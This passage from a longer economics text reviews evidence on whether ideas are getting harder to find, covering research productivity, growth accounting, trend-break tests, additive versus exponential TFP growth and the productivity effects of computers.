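The evidence for a negative φ comes mainly from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2017), which defines research productivity as a growth rate divided by the number of researchers who produced it. This ratio is constant in Romer's model, so the paper tests whether it is constant in practice.

To count researchers, they divide spending on research and development (R&D) by the average income of college-educated men. This gives an "effective" number of researchers, in which less talented researchers count for less because they earn less.

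Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of 35 percent a year. Between 1971 and 2014 that rate barely changed, while the effective number of researchers at chip firms and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year.

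Other choices of which firms' spending to include give falls of 8-fold to 26-fold. Intel's spending alone gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

Research effort across the American economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. TFP growth drifted down over the same period, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. At that pace it halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant. The table gives a selection of results, with the φ that each implies if λ is 1 in the last column. The authors do not calculate φ for medicine, where they measure progress in years of life saved.

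| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Yearly change in research productivity | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | −5% | −2.4 |
| Moore's law | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.8 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% | −6.2 |
| Cotton yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | 1.9 |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | −7.2% | – |
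| Listed firms, by sales | three decades | 3.8-fold | −11.1% | −0.1 |

Cotton is an exception to the decline in research productivity under the broader definition of research, and cancer is a partial one. Years of life saved per clinical trial rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. In some fields, ideas apparently get easier to find before they get harder to find.

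Most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from the rise in research effort. Slower TFP growth adds less than a factor of two. The aggregate result is therefore a new form of the old objection to Romer's model, that growth did not rise even though research grew enormously.

Bloom and colleagues find steep declines in research productivity within single crops, diseases and firms. These declines are evidence against one defence of constant research productivity, which is that an expanding economy keeps adding products, so total research can rise while research per product stays the same, as in Peretto's model. Research aimed at entirely new products could still have constant productivity if the amount of it had not grown. Bloom and colleagues consider this unlikely, because they see no reason in existing models why such research would not grow with the population.

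"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, and its authors concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Measured by the number of transistors added, research productivity rose. Chip density grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each researcher was adding more than 100,000 times as many transistors a year at the end as at the start.

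Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of constant percentage gains as the benchmark. They are the right benchmark for forecasting percentage growth. For the economy as a whole, a φ below zero means that even absolute gains have become harder to achieve.

### Patents, markets and mismeasurement

Bloom and colleagues measure ideas by the growth that follows, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) match US patents to Census Bureau records of all private firms with employees. They then examine separately how research leads to patents and how patents relate to growth.

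Patents per dollar of R&D, adjusted for inflation, rose between 1977 and 2017. The ratio fell among publicly traded companies, the group in Bloom and colleagues' firm-level data, but those companies account for a shrinking share of patents. The number of breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, also rose relative to spending. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10 percent more on research later got about 2.6 percent more patents. By the mid-2010s, such a firm got 4.8 percent more.

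The link between a firm's patents and its later productivity growth did not weaken either. The decline was in the part of firms' growth that their own patents do not predict.

In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) reach a similar conclusion for manufacturing without using patents. They estimate that the return on an extra dollar of accumulated R&D has doubled since the 1970s. They also ask why companies would keep spending more on research if its productivity were falling 8 to 10 percent a year. They argue that overall growth is weak because firms' inventions now make rivals' products obsolete more quickly, so each gain lasts less time.

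But companies could rationally spend more on research even as it gets harder, because an improvement is worth more in a larger market. Bloom and colleagues offer this explanation for chips, where demand grew so fast that research remained worthwhile despite its declining productivity.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* attributes slower growth to markets becoming worse at rewarding good firms. It cites evidence that the average firm's productivity has grown as fast as before but that less productive firms have gained market share. It also notes that the stock market now values the average patent less. The essay acknowledges that the reason for this change in markets is still unclear.

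Patents are an imperfect measure too, since many ideas are never patented and the standards for granting patents change. Fort and colleagues also say that part of the missing growth may come from weaker spillovers, where firms gain less from other firms' ideas. If so, ideas would be as easy to patent as ever but would contribute less to the economy, which is close to what Bloom and colleagues claim.

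Research effort is also hard to measure. Bloom and colleagues' medical results rely on counts of publications, including those labeled as clinical trials in a medical database. *Counting Clinical Trials* (2024) concludes that the apparent fall in the productivity of drug research comes from errors in such counts. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) identifies at least five measures of research productivity that do not move together.

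Research effort has still grown much faster than productivity. A projection from the past ratio of the two is the same whether the cause is scarce ideas or weak markets. But the projection is less reliable if the cause is weak markets, because a government can change the rules of competition but can't replace the easy discoveries that have already been made.

### Where the two percent came from

In 2002 Charles Jones used the semi-endogenous model to divide American growth into its sources. The table shows two later versions of this accounting, in percentage points a year. Jones's rounded figures are for GDP per person since the 1950s, and Fernald and Jones's are for GDP per hour from 1950 to 2007.

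| Source of growth | Jones | Fernald and Jones |
|---|---|---|
| More capital relative to output | 0 | about 0 |
| Schooling and other skills | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 | does not apply |
| Better allocation of talent | 0.3 | not separated |
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Population growth | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Only the growth in the last row of the table can continue indefinitely. Schooling rose by a little under a year per decade through the twentieth century, and each extra year raises a worker's earnings by 5 to 7 percent. Schooling has since levelled off, with about 85 percent of young Americans finishing high school and a third finishing a four-year college. The share of people in work rose from about 55 to 62 percent as women took jobs, and it cannot pass 100 percent.

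Better allocation of talent refers mainly to the decline in discrimination that had kept women and Black Americans out of jobs they were good at. That gain will end when everyone is in the right job, if not sooner. Jones calls the 0.3-point estimate for this gain uncertain because another study found that resource allocation within manufacturing got worse.

Jones largely assumes how much growth comes from a rising population and how much from a rising share of workers in research. He attributes 1 percentage point of growth to new ideas and assumes that each 1 percent rise in research effort adds a third of a percent to the stock of ideas. Since the labour force grew about 1 percent a year, population growth accounts for 0.3 points, and the rising share of workers in research accounts for the other 0.7.

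Two studies of migration suggest a much larger effect. One, on Europeans who moved to the United States between 1880 and 1920, puts the ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. The other, on Germans resettled in West Germany after the Second World War, puts it at 0.89. Jones suspects that these figures include activity that merely moved from one region to another.

If 0.89 were right, 1 percent population growth would support 0.9 percent income growth, nearly three times Jones's figure. But research effort would then have grown only about 1.1 percent a year, far less than the official measures show. Jones accepts that those measures may be wrong. For instance, they leave out much of the work of starting new firms, and most of the R&D they count is in manufacturing, which employs less than a tenth of American workers.

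The accounting also gives no date for the slowdown. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two in every thousand people. If that share rose 2 percent a year, it would take roughly a century to reach 1 percent, so an eventual limit on the share is of little use in forecasting growth over the next few decades.

The number of researchers is already growing more slowly in rich countries. In the United States, it grew 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and 2.1 percent from 2003 to 2018. Across the rich countries of the OECD, growth fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. With China and Russia included, it barely fell, from 3.2 percent between 1991 and 2003 to 3.0 percent afterwards. The size of the slowdown therefore depends on how much Chinese research advances the frontier rather than helping China catch up, and nobody has measured that well.

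### Gordon's one-time inventions

Robert Gordon, an economic historian at Northwestern University, also expects slow growth, but argues from the history of particular inventions. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012) and *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he credits the fast growth of the mid-twentieth century to inventions of the late nineteenth, including electric power, the internal combustion engine, and running water with indoor plumbing. Their effects took most of a century to play out.

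Many of those gains could happen only once. Travel went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet and then stopped getting faster. Piped water freed women from carrying water, and heating and air conditioning made homes comfortable all year. A country can also move from farms to cities only once. In Gordon's view, computers have changed a narrower part of life, mostly communication, entertainment and office work.

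Gordon also argues that several "headwinds" would slow growth even if invention continued at its old pace. His 2012 list has six: an ageing population, stalled progress in education, rising inequality, globalisation, the cost of energy and environmental protection, and household and government debt. Not all of them affect frontier growth. Rising inequality, for example, holds back the typical household's income, but GDP per person is an average, so it can still grow at the same rate.

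The 2016 book forecasts that GDP per person will grow 0.8 percent a year from 2015 to 2040, and output per hour 1.2 percent. As Bloom and colleagues summarise the view, the strong productivity growth of 1996–2004 was temporary, and the best we can hope for is a return to the slower pace of 1973–96.

Gordon's forecast has so far been much too low. At 0.8 percent a year, output per person would have risen about 8 percent between 2014 and 2024. It rose 20 percent, or 1.8 percent a year. The fall in unemployment, from an average of 6.2 percent in 2014 to 4.0 percent in 2024, accounts for only about 0.2 points of that annual growth. The remaining 1.6 points or so are still about twice what he forecast. Output per hour in private business outside farming also grew 2.2 percent in 2025, though a single year is weak evidence.

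Growth would have to almost stop over the remaining fifteen years of the forecast period for Gordon's average to prove correct. If output per person grew by an average of 0.8 percent a year from 2014 to 2040, it would end only about 3 percent above its 2024 level. The record is weaker evidence against Jones's model, in which growth declines over decades with no specified starting date.

Gordon's forecast depends on the claim that no inventions on the scale of the great ones are coming. A history of past inventions cannot establish that, and the fact that the great ones happened only once is weak evidence for it. Railways and steam engines also happened only once, and growth continued because other inventions followed.

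### A shrinking population

The 0.3 percent forecast assumes that the population grows 1 percent a year for ever. If it shrinks instead, growth in living standards eventually stops. Jones derives this from the same equation, with a number of researchers that falls at a constant rate η (eta). If technology starts at A₀ and initially grows at rate g₀, it approaches a ceiling:

A* = A₀ × (1 + (1 − φ)g₀/(λη))^(1/(1 − φ))

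If φ is −2, λ is 1, initial growth is 1 percent a year and the research workforce shrinks 1 percent a year, the bracket is 1 + 3, and its cube root is 1.59. Technology would never rise more than 59 percent above its starting level. Half of that gain would come in the first 50 years, by which time growth would have fallen below 0.3 percent a year.

In Romer's model, where φ is 1, technology also has a ceiling, and with the same numbers it can rise at most 2.7-fold. If the number of researchers shrinks 1 percent a year, all future researchers together do only as much work as today's number of researchers would do in 100 years. That finite amount of research produces a finite number of ideas, unless ideas get easier to find as they accumulate.

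Jones calls this outcome the "empty planet", after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. Living standards level off while the population shrinks towards zero. If the population grows instead, incomes in the same model rise without limit. The outcome depends on whether women have, on average, more or fewer than about 2.1 children.

Women in most rich countries already have fewer than two children on average. The United Nations figures that Jones uses, for 2015–20, show 1.7 children per woman in high-income countries as a group, 1.8 in the United States, 1.3 in Italy, 2.2 in India and 2.5 worldwide. The UN's 2024 projections put the world average lower, at about 2.2, and China's at about 1.0. They show world population rising from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then declining slowly.

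On that path, population would grow by an average of a little under 0.4 percent a year until it peaks in the 2080s. With Jones's ratio of one third, that would support income growth of only about 0.1 percent a year. An empty planet is still some way off, but frontier research has so far come mostly from countries where birth rates are already below replacement.

The result also holds only if the population never stops shrinking. Birth rates could recover after a century of decline, and a smaller population would then grow again with all the knowledge it had accumulated. Demographers can predict little about birth rates that far ahead.

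### Researchers not yet found

The number of researchers can grow for a long time even if the population doesn't, because so few talented people now become researchers. The United States, western Europe and Japan together have about a billion people, and China and India each have more than that. In 1978 China produced almost no doctorates in science and engineering. Fernald and Jones report that by 2010 it was producing 25 percent more than the United States.

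Jones imagines the world's research workforce growing three- to sevenfold as poorer countries develop. With a ratio of one third, that would eventually raise incomes by 44 to 91 percent. If half of that gain came within a century, it would raise annual growth by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points.

Women are another large group of potential inventors. They made up less than 3 percent of American inventors in 1976 and still less than 12 percent in 2016. Jones cites an estimate that removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to growth over the next century. Children from poor neighbourhoods are also much less likely to become inventors than richer children with the same test scores, partly because they rarely meet any inventors.

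These gains would be large, but they too have limits. Adding Jones's figures to the 0.3 points from population growth of 1 percent gives growth of 0.8 to 1 percent a year. That is about half the historical rate, even with faster population growth than the UN projects. Growth would stay at 2 percent only if the share of people in research also kept rising quickly.

Machines that do research could remove growth's dependence on births. In Jones's model, though, automating research is not always enough for explosive growth. With φ at −2, fully automating research would raise the long-run growth rate only from a third to a half of population growth if people still had to produce all the goods. Growth explodes if machines can also do all the production work, because that restores the feedback from output to ideas. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* adds that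 large numbers of AI researchers are the right remedy if Bloom and colleagues are correct, but may not be if the problem is getting inventions to market.

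## Has frontier growth really been constant?

Most formal tests detect no lasting change in the growth rate of American GDP per person since 1870. But most other rich countries shifted to a faster rate during the twentieth century, and American productivity growth has varied much more than growth in GDP per person. According to one recent argument, productivity does not grow by a constant percentage, and its percentage growth rate will keep falling.

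### What a break test looks for

A test for a change in growth usually starts from an equation for the logarithm of income:

log income = a + g × t + c × D + d × S + u

Here t is the year and g is the growth rate before a possible break. D is 0 before the break and 1 after it, and S counts the years since the break. u covers booms, slumps and anything else that moves income away from the trend line.

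If c and d are both zero, the trend is constant. If only c differs from zero, the economy has had a level shift. For example, a c of −0.1 leaves income permanently about 10 percent below its earlier trend, but growing as fast as before. If d differs from zero, the growth rate has changed, which is a trend break.

Whether a change counts as a break depends on how long shocks last. Suppose this year's u equals ρ (rho) times last year's u, plus a new shock. If ρ is 0.8, a slump that lowers income by 10 percent leaves a loss of about 1 percent ten years later. If ρ is exactly 1, which economists call a unit root, the loss never fades, and income drifts as shocks accumulate.

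In Charles Jones's figures, American growth was 0.47 percentage points a year faster from 1929 to 2007 than before 1929. Suppose, for illustration, that yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 4 percent. If the shocks are permanent, luck would produce a gap that large about half the time, even if the underlying rate never changed. If a fifth of each shock fades every year, luck would produce such a gap only about 1 percent of the time. These estimates assume that 1929 was chosen in advance. A researcher who searches the whole record for the most striking date needs a larger gap as evidence that the rate changed.

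Kejriwal and Lopez (2011), in *Unit Roots, Level Shifts and Trend Breaks in Per Capita Output*, describe the resulting problem as circular. Researchers who ignore a real break tend to mistake fading shocks for permanent ones, but the standard tests for a break require them to know already whether shocks are permanent.

### Tests on income per person

Ben-David and Papell (1994), in *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, studied income per person in 16 countries, with data that mostly ran from 1870 to 1989. For each country, they tried every possible break year and kept the one that gave the strongest evidence against permanent shocks. These years fell around the Second World War for ten countries, around the First World War for Britain, Finland and Sweden, and between 1927 and 1929 for Australia, Canada and the United States.

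In 15 of the 16 countries, income per person grew faster after the break than before it. On average, the new rate was nearly two and a half times the old one. Some of the faster growth was recovery from war or depression, so Ben-David and Papell extended each country's old trend line and measured growth only after actual income had climbed back to it. The table gives some of the results, in percent a year.

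| Country | Break year | Growth on the old trend | Growth after regaining it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1928 | 2.39 | 2.34 |
| United States | 1929 | 1.69 | 1.90 |
| United Kingdom | 1918 | 1.08 | 1.73 |
| France | 1939 | 1.20 | 3.14 |
| Japan | 1944 | 1.91 | 5.64 |

Canada and the United States returned to roughly their old growth paths, while thirteen other countries rose above theirs and kept growing faster than before. Countries whose income fell most at the break tended to speed up most, and Ben-David and Papell suggest, following the economist Mancur Olson, that upheaval broke up entrenched interest groups that had been holding growth back. Catch-up is at least as good an explanation, since France, for example, had regained its pre-war trend by about 1950 but was still far poorer than the United States.

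Papell and Prodan (2014), in *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth*, used 139 years of data and found that a constant trend fitted only the United States and Canada. Three other OECD countries had level shifts, and seven OECD and four Asian countries had changes in the growth rate.

Kejriwal and Lopez distrust the older tests for permanent shocks, including the kind that Ben-David and Papell used. Those tests pick the break date that makes fading shocks look most likely, and they allow for a break only if shocks fade. The tests can therefore wrongly indicate that shocks fade when the shocks are permanent and the series has one real break. Kejriwal and Lopez first tested for a change in slope, using methods that work whether or not shocks are permanent. Where they found none, they looked for level shifts. They then tested for permanent shocks (a unit root), taking account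 of the breaks they had found.

They applied this to 19 OECD countries from 1870 to 2006 and allowed up to two breaks in each.

| Result | Countries |
|---|---|
| Constant trend | Canada |
| Two level shifts, same growth rate | Australia, Denmark, United States |
| One change in growth rate | Finland, Norway, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Two changes in growth rate | Austria, Belgium, Germany, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand |
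| Unclear | France, Switzerland |

Some of the changes were downward. Japanese growth reached 7.64 percent a year after the Second World War and dropped to 2.76 percent after the 1973 oil shock, as one would expect of a country that had already done much of its catching up.

The US growth rate stays the same in both classifications, but they differ on whether the United States had level shifts. Kejriwal and Lopez date these shifts to the Great Depression and the Second World War, so the disagreement is over how to classify a slump and a wartime boom that largely cancelled out.

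Kejriwal and Lopez could not reject permanent shocks in any of the 19 countries. This does not prove that shocks are permanent, because 137 yearly observations cannot easily distinguish a permanent shock from one that fades over decades. The United States is the best candidate for fading shocks, because it was the only one of Ben-David and Papell's 16 countries for which a simple test without breaks rejected permanence at the 5 percent level. But with 16 countries, chance alone would produce about one such rejection.

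If shocks are permanent, American income has no trend line to return to. With yearly shocks of 4 percent, a forecaster who knew the true growth rate could still easily find income a third higher or a quarter lower than predicted after 50 years. Because the tests can't distinguish a half-point change in growth from luck, they only modestly support the claim that the rate never changed. Their results are consistent with exactly 2 percent throughout, but also with 1.7 percent in one half of the record and 2.2 percent in the other.

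### Productivity in waves

Output per hour has grown much less steadily. In *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries*, Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2014) built comparable series of output per hour and TFP for 13 countries. They smoothed yearly growth to show swings lasting about 30 years, then tested for breaks in the trend, treating the world wars separately.

Bergeaud and colleagues found one big wave of productivity growth and one small one. Before the First World War, American output per hour grew about 1.6 percent a year and total factor productivity (TFP) about 1 percent. Growth picked up in the 1920s, turned negative for about five years at the start of the Depression, and then ran at around 5 percent a year for both measures after 1933. Growth was slower after the war and dropped clearly again at the end of the 1960s. The big wave reached Europe and Japan only after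 1945. Bergeaud and colleagues, like Robert Gordon, link the big wave to the great inventions of the late nineteenth century.

The small wave came with computers. American productivity growth broke upward in the mid-1990s and downward again in the mid-2000s, before the financial crisis.

Smoothing can produce apparent waves in almost any noisy series, so the break tests are stronger evidence than the smoothed curves. But the tests fit straight lines to the logarithm of productivity and treat departures from those lines as temporary. If shocks to productivity are permanent, as Kejriwal and Lopez suspect shocks to income are, the tests will report too many breaks. Some of the rise after 1933 was also ordinary recovery from the Depression. The big wave is large enough to remain credible despite these problems, but the evidence for the small one, which lasted about a decade, is weaker.

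### How hours and schooling hide the waves

GDP per person is output per hour multiplied by hours worked per person, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. If output per hour grows 2.5 percent a year while hours per person fall 0.5 percent, GDP per person grows 2 percent. If growth in output per hour then slows to 1.5 percent and hours per person rise 0.5 percent, GDP per person still grows 2 percent. On a log scale, it would follow a straight line even though productivity growth had dropped by 1 percentage point.

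Something like this happened in the United States. Output per hour grew rapidly in the six years to 1939, but income per person had only just passed its 1929 peak by then because unemployment and shorter working weeks had cut the hours people worked. From the 1960s, by contrast, productivity growth slowed but a growing share of Americans had jobs.

The offset is partly causal. Extra hours tend to add less output than existing ones, for instance because new workers have less experience, so a rise in employment lowers average output per hour. Bergeaud and colleagues cite an estimate by Renaud Bourlès and Gilbert Cette that rising employment and a slower fall in working hours explain two thirds of the American productivity slowdown of the late 1960s.

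Rising education can also keep income growing at the same rate while technology improves more slowly, because better-educated workers produce more per hour. Bergeaud and colleagues count every hour of work as equal, so their measure of TFP includes the gains from schooling, while the official American measure excludes them.

The offsets were never complete, and income growth also slowed after 1973, though less sharply. Still, steady income growth is poor evidence that technology advanced at a steady rate.

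### Fixed amounts instead of fixed percentages

The post-war slowdown in TFP may be a slowdown only when one measures it in percentages. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, compares two descriptions of TFP, which starts at A₀ and changes over t years:

exponential: A = A₀ × (1 + g)^t

additive: A = A₀ + b × t

In the additive version, which is the linear growth described earlier, TFP rises by a fixed amount b each year. Philippon finds that American TFP, set at 1 in 1947, rose by about 0.0245 every year. That was growth of 2.45 percent in 1947 but only about half that by the late 1980s, because TFP had doubled.

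The main evidence comes from forecasts. Philippon fitted both versions to American data for 1947–83 and extended them to 2019. The additive line stayed close to the actual path, and the exponential curve ended far above it. He then used data from 1890 onward to make a new ten-year forecast every year, with a trend that adjusted slowly to recent data. The typical error was about a quarter larger for the exponential forecasts than for the additive ones, and 44 percent larger when the forecasts covered twenty years. The additive version also did better in each of the 23 countries with long TFP series.

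Philippon insists on testing growth models by their forecasts because almost any rising curve fits past data. American GDP per person since 1890, the textbook example of exponential growth, fits a quadratic curve slightly better than an exponential one. At the end of the series, the exponential curve is off by about 13 percent.

The additive version needs one break to fit the full American record. A statistical test puts the break in 1933, though any date from the late 1920s to the start of the Second World War is plausible. The yearly increment more than tripled after the break. For earlier centuries, Philippon used British data and found breaks around 1650 and 1830. He had no data on hours worked, so he had to infer TFP from GDP per person. He interprets the breaks of 1830 and 1933 as delayed effects of new general-purpose technologies. In his account, new ideas between breaks add to existing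 knowledge without multiplying it.

Philippon supports this with a thought experiment in which the productivity boom of the 1930s came twenty years earlier. If growth is exponential, every later gain would have built on a higher base, and TFP today would be 58 percent higher, compared with about 10 percent higher if growth is additive. Philippon finds the 58 percent figure implausible, but it is unclear how much weight anyone's intuition about such a history deserves.

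### How strong is the evidence?

In *Report likelihood ratios*, Ege Erdil objected that Philippon never calculated how much more probable the data are under one version than the other. Erdil did this for American TFP since 1954 and found that the data were about 50 times as probable under the additive version, which looks decisive.

But most of that advantage came from how the two versions treat volatility, not from the trend. Yearly swings in American TFP growth have become smaller since the 1950s. The additive version predicts this, because a shock of constant size is a smaller percentage of a larger total, while a simple exponential version assumes that the percentage swings stay the same size. When Erdil let the size of the swings change over time in both versions, the ratio fell from 50 to 1.56. Someone who initially considered the two versions equally likely would then give the additive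 one a 61 percent chance.

For Britain since the Middle Ages, Erdil gave both versions the same number of breaks, at the dates Philippon had chosen for the additive version. The exponential version did better by a factor of 3,742. Erdil does not take that number literally, because his software may not have found the best fit, but it suggests that the long British record does not support the additive version.

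Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, in effect answer the American half of this criticism. (Callum Jones is a different economist from Charles and Benjamin Jones.) They let the trend drift in both the exponential and additive versions, began with a 90 percent weight on the exponential one, and updated the weights based on how well each predicted TFP ten years ahead. The weights barely changed with data up to 1960, but by 2022 nearly all the weight was on the additive version. This held when they let the size of the shocks change up to three times, and when they allowed the exponential version two trend breaks and the additive version only one.

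The near-certainty is probably too strong. Ten-year forecasts made in successive years share nine of their ten years, so adding up their scores counts much of the same evidence repeatedly. Jones and colleagues scale the evidence down to a quarter, which helps but may not be enough. They also say they could not rule out a path that curves upward less than an exponential one. The international results add less than the number of countries suggests, because most of those countries were catching up after the war, and their growth would have slowed as the gap closed regardless of how the frontier was growing. Taiwan's TFP rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017 in nearly a straight line, but this is weak evidence about the United States.

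Even with these caveats, the percentage growth of American TFP has fallen a good deal since the 1950s. A model in which TFP rises by the same amount each year describes this fall with fewer assumptions than an exponential trend whose rate keeps changing. But that model may only be a convenient summary of one long decline in growth.

The result also depends on the definition of TFP. Philippon treats TFP as a multiplier on the whole of production and counts the gains from schooling as part of it. A straight line fits equally well if TFP excludes schooling and multiplies labour alone. If one measure follows a straight line over the long run, the other generally does not, and Philippon acknowledges that there is no clear statistical reason to choose between them.

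Theory does not settle the question either. The ideas production function gives constant increments if φ is zero and the number of researchers is fixed, but American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s. If φ were zero and no effort were duplicated, the yearly increment should also have grown 23-fold. So either most of the extra research was duplication, or ideas became harder to find just fast enough to offset the added effort.

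### What a straight line implies

Income would not grow in a straight line even if TFP did, because capital grows along with technology. Output per hour eventually rises in proportion to TFP raised to the power 1/(1 − α), where α is capital's share. Philippon assumes that α is 0.3, so output per hour grows about 1.43 times as fast as TFP. The table extends his post-war line, assuming that capital keeps pace.

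| Year | TFP (1947 = 1) | TFP growth | Growth of output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.00 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 1983 | 1.88 | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 2019 | 2.76 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 2060 | 3.77 | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 2100 | 4.75 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

On this path, if hours per person stay the same, Americans in 2100 would be about 2.2 times as rich as in 2019, compared with five times as rich at 2 percent a year. Percentage growth would slow, though the yearly gain in goods and services would be about a quarter larger in 2100 than in 2019. This forecast does not depend on birth rates or on any claim that the great inventions are over.

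The forecast holds only until the next break. Philippon suggests that breaks arrive at random, with a chance of roughly 0.5 to 1 percent a year, which implies a 31 to 52 percent chance of at least one by 2100. In his model, each break sets a new increment, and the three past breaks set it at 0.35, 0.82 and 3.26 percent of TFP at the time. A repeat of the 1930s break would push TFP growth back above 3 percent, while a repeat of the 1830 break would leave it slightly lower than it is now.

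Over many such breaks, additive growth averages out to exponential growth, because each new increment is proportional to the level already reached. If future breaks are on average as large as the past three, expected TFP grows by roughly 0.7 percent a year in the long run. The additive and exponential readings therefore differ mainly in how they describe growth within an era.

In *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, Jason Crawford of The Roots of Progress finds the twentieth-century evidence compelling but the model incomplete. He points out that growth over the very long run has been faster than exponential, so breaks ought to become larger and more frequent. A constant yearly chance of a break does not produce that pattern, and the model does not predict a break's size. Philippon's three breaks do get larger and closer together, but three cases are hardly enough to establish a rule. Crawford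 also asks why computers did not cause a visible break, and whether one is still to come, as electricity's break came decades after the first power stations.

### What data would settle it

More years of American TFP data would help distinguish a straight line from an exponential curve, but slowly. Jones and colleagues calculate that the two become distinguishable after about ten years if growth starts at 2 percent and random errors in the level of TFP are about 1 percent. At today's growth rate of about 0.9 percent, the same formula gives 22 years. Both estimates assume that the errors do not accumulate. If each year's 1 percent shock is permanent, it would take more than 50 years.

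American TFP growth in 2025, including the gains from a better-qualified workforce, was about 1.2 percent by the government's figures, while Philippon's line for the private sector implies 0.9 percent. A gap that small in one year doesn't settle whether the line is right, because yearly TFP growth has had a standard deviation of 1.5 points since the war. A decade of growth at 2 percent or more would be stronger evidence against the additive version, which could explain it only as a new break.

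Older records could give an answer sooner. Reliable British data on hours worked before 1890 would show whether the breaks of 1650 and 1830 were changes in productivity or in how much people worked. Applying Kejriwal and Lopez's method to output per hour, instead of income per person, would show how many of the productivity waves remain after allowing for permanent shocks.

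## Did computers change the growth rate?

In July 1987, Robert Solow wrote in a *New York Times* book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had been buying computers for decades, yet productivity had grown slowly since 1973. Economists called this the Solow paradox. In *Long-Term Growth and Productivity Trends*, Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2018) quote Solow's line as a warning against impatience with new technology.

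Eight years later, productivity growth roughly doubled. The table shows average growth in output per hour and TFP, in percent a year, for American private business outside farming. Output per hour comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2025), and TFP comes from the Bureau's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). The output per hour series starts in 1987, so its 1973–95 figure comes from Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh's *Explaining a Productive Decade* (2007).

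| Period | Output per hour | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–95 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 2004–19 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Since 2019 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

After 2004, output per hour grew at almost exactly its 1987–95 pace. It was about 15 percent above an extension of the 1987–95 trend in 2004, and still about 15 percent above it in 2019. The boom therefore looks more like a level shift spread over nine years than a lasting change in the growth rate.

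The boom is harder to see in GDP per person, partly because the average American worked less in its second half. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours worked grew 1.7 percent a year in the 1990s but only 0.1 percent a year from 2000 to 2007, more slowly than the population.

### Making computers and using them

Computers can raise productivity through three channels, and growth accounting tries to measure each one.

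When computer makers become more efficient, the effect on productivity growth in the whole economy is roughly their own productivity growth multiplied by their share of output. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel 2000) works through Robert Gordon's figures for the industry. From late 1995 to 1999, output per hour in computer manufacturing grew 35.1 percent a year and computers made up 1.5 percent of business output, so the industry contributed 0.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth. From 1972 to 1995, the figures were 25.1 percent and 0.9 percent, for a contribution of 0.2 points. Computer manufacturing therefore added 0.3 points to the acceleration in productivity between the two periods.

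Other industries can buy more computers as prices fall. An insurance clerk with a better computer handles more claims an hour, and growth accounting attributes the extra output to capital, not TFP. In the early 1990s the stock of computer hardware grew about 17 percent a year but earned only 1.4 percent of business income, so it added about a quarter of a percentage point to annual output growth. Oliner and Sichel made this point in 1994 in answer to Solow. They argued that there was no paradox, because computers were still a small part of the capital stock and people had expected too much of them.

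Industries that use computers can also produce more with the same workers and equipment, usually by reorganising. Wal-Mart, for example, rebuilt its supply chain around information technology (IT). Such gains raise TFP in retailing, and growth accounting cannot separate them from improvements unrelated to computers.

The estimates for the first two channels depend on assumptions. To work out what computers earn, Oliner and Sichel assume that every kind of capital brings its owner the same net return, which was about 4 percent in 1997. A personal computer lost about 30 percent of its value a year to depreciation and another 34 percent to falling prices, so it had to earn 68 percent a year to be worth buying. The method assumes computers earned that 68 percent, so the estimated contribution would have been the same even if firms had wasted half their computer budgets.

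Economists infer efficiency gains in making computers from prices. If chip prices fall steeply while chipmakers' costs hold steady, they conclude that chipmaking has become more efficient. But falling profit margins would also lower prices. Oliner and Sichel checked for this using Intel's net profit margin, which had risen from 20 percent in 1990–95 to 25 percent in 1996–99. Later research by Oliner, Sichel and Ana Aizcorbe found that chipmakers' markups over cost did narrow between 1995 and 2001, so some of the apparent speed-up in chip technology came from lower markups.

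### Splitting up the acceleration

In the data available in 2000, growth in output per hour rose from about 1.6 percent a year in 1991–95 to almost 2.7 percent in 1996–99. Oliner and Sichel attributed almost half a percentage point of the rise to the growing use of IT and another quarter of a point to more efficient production of computers and the chips inside them. Together, the two accounted for about two-thirds of the acceleration.

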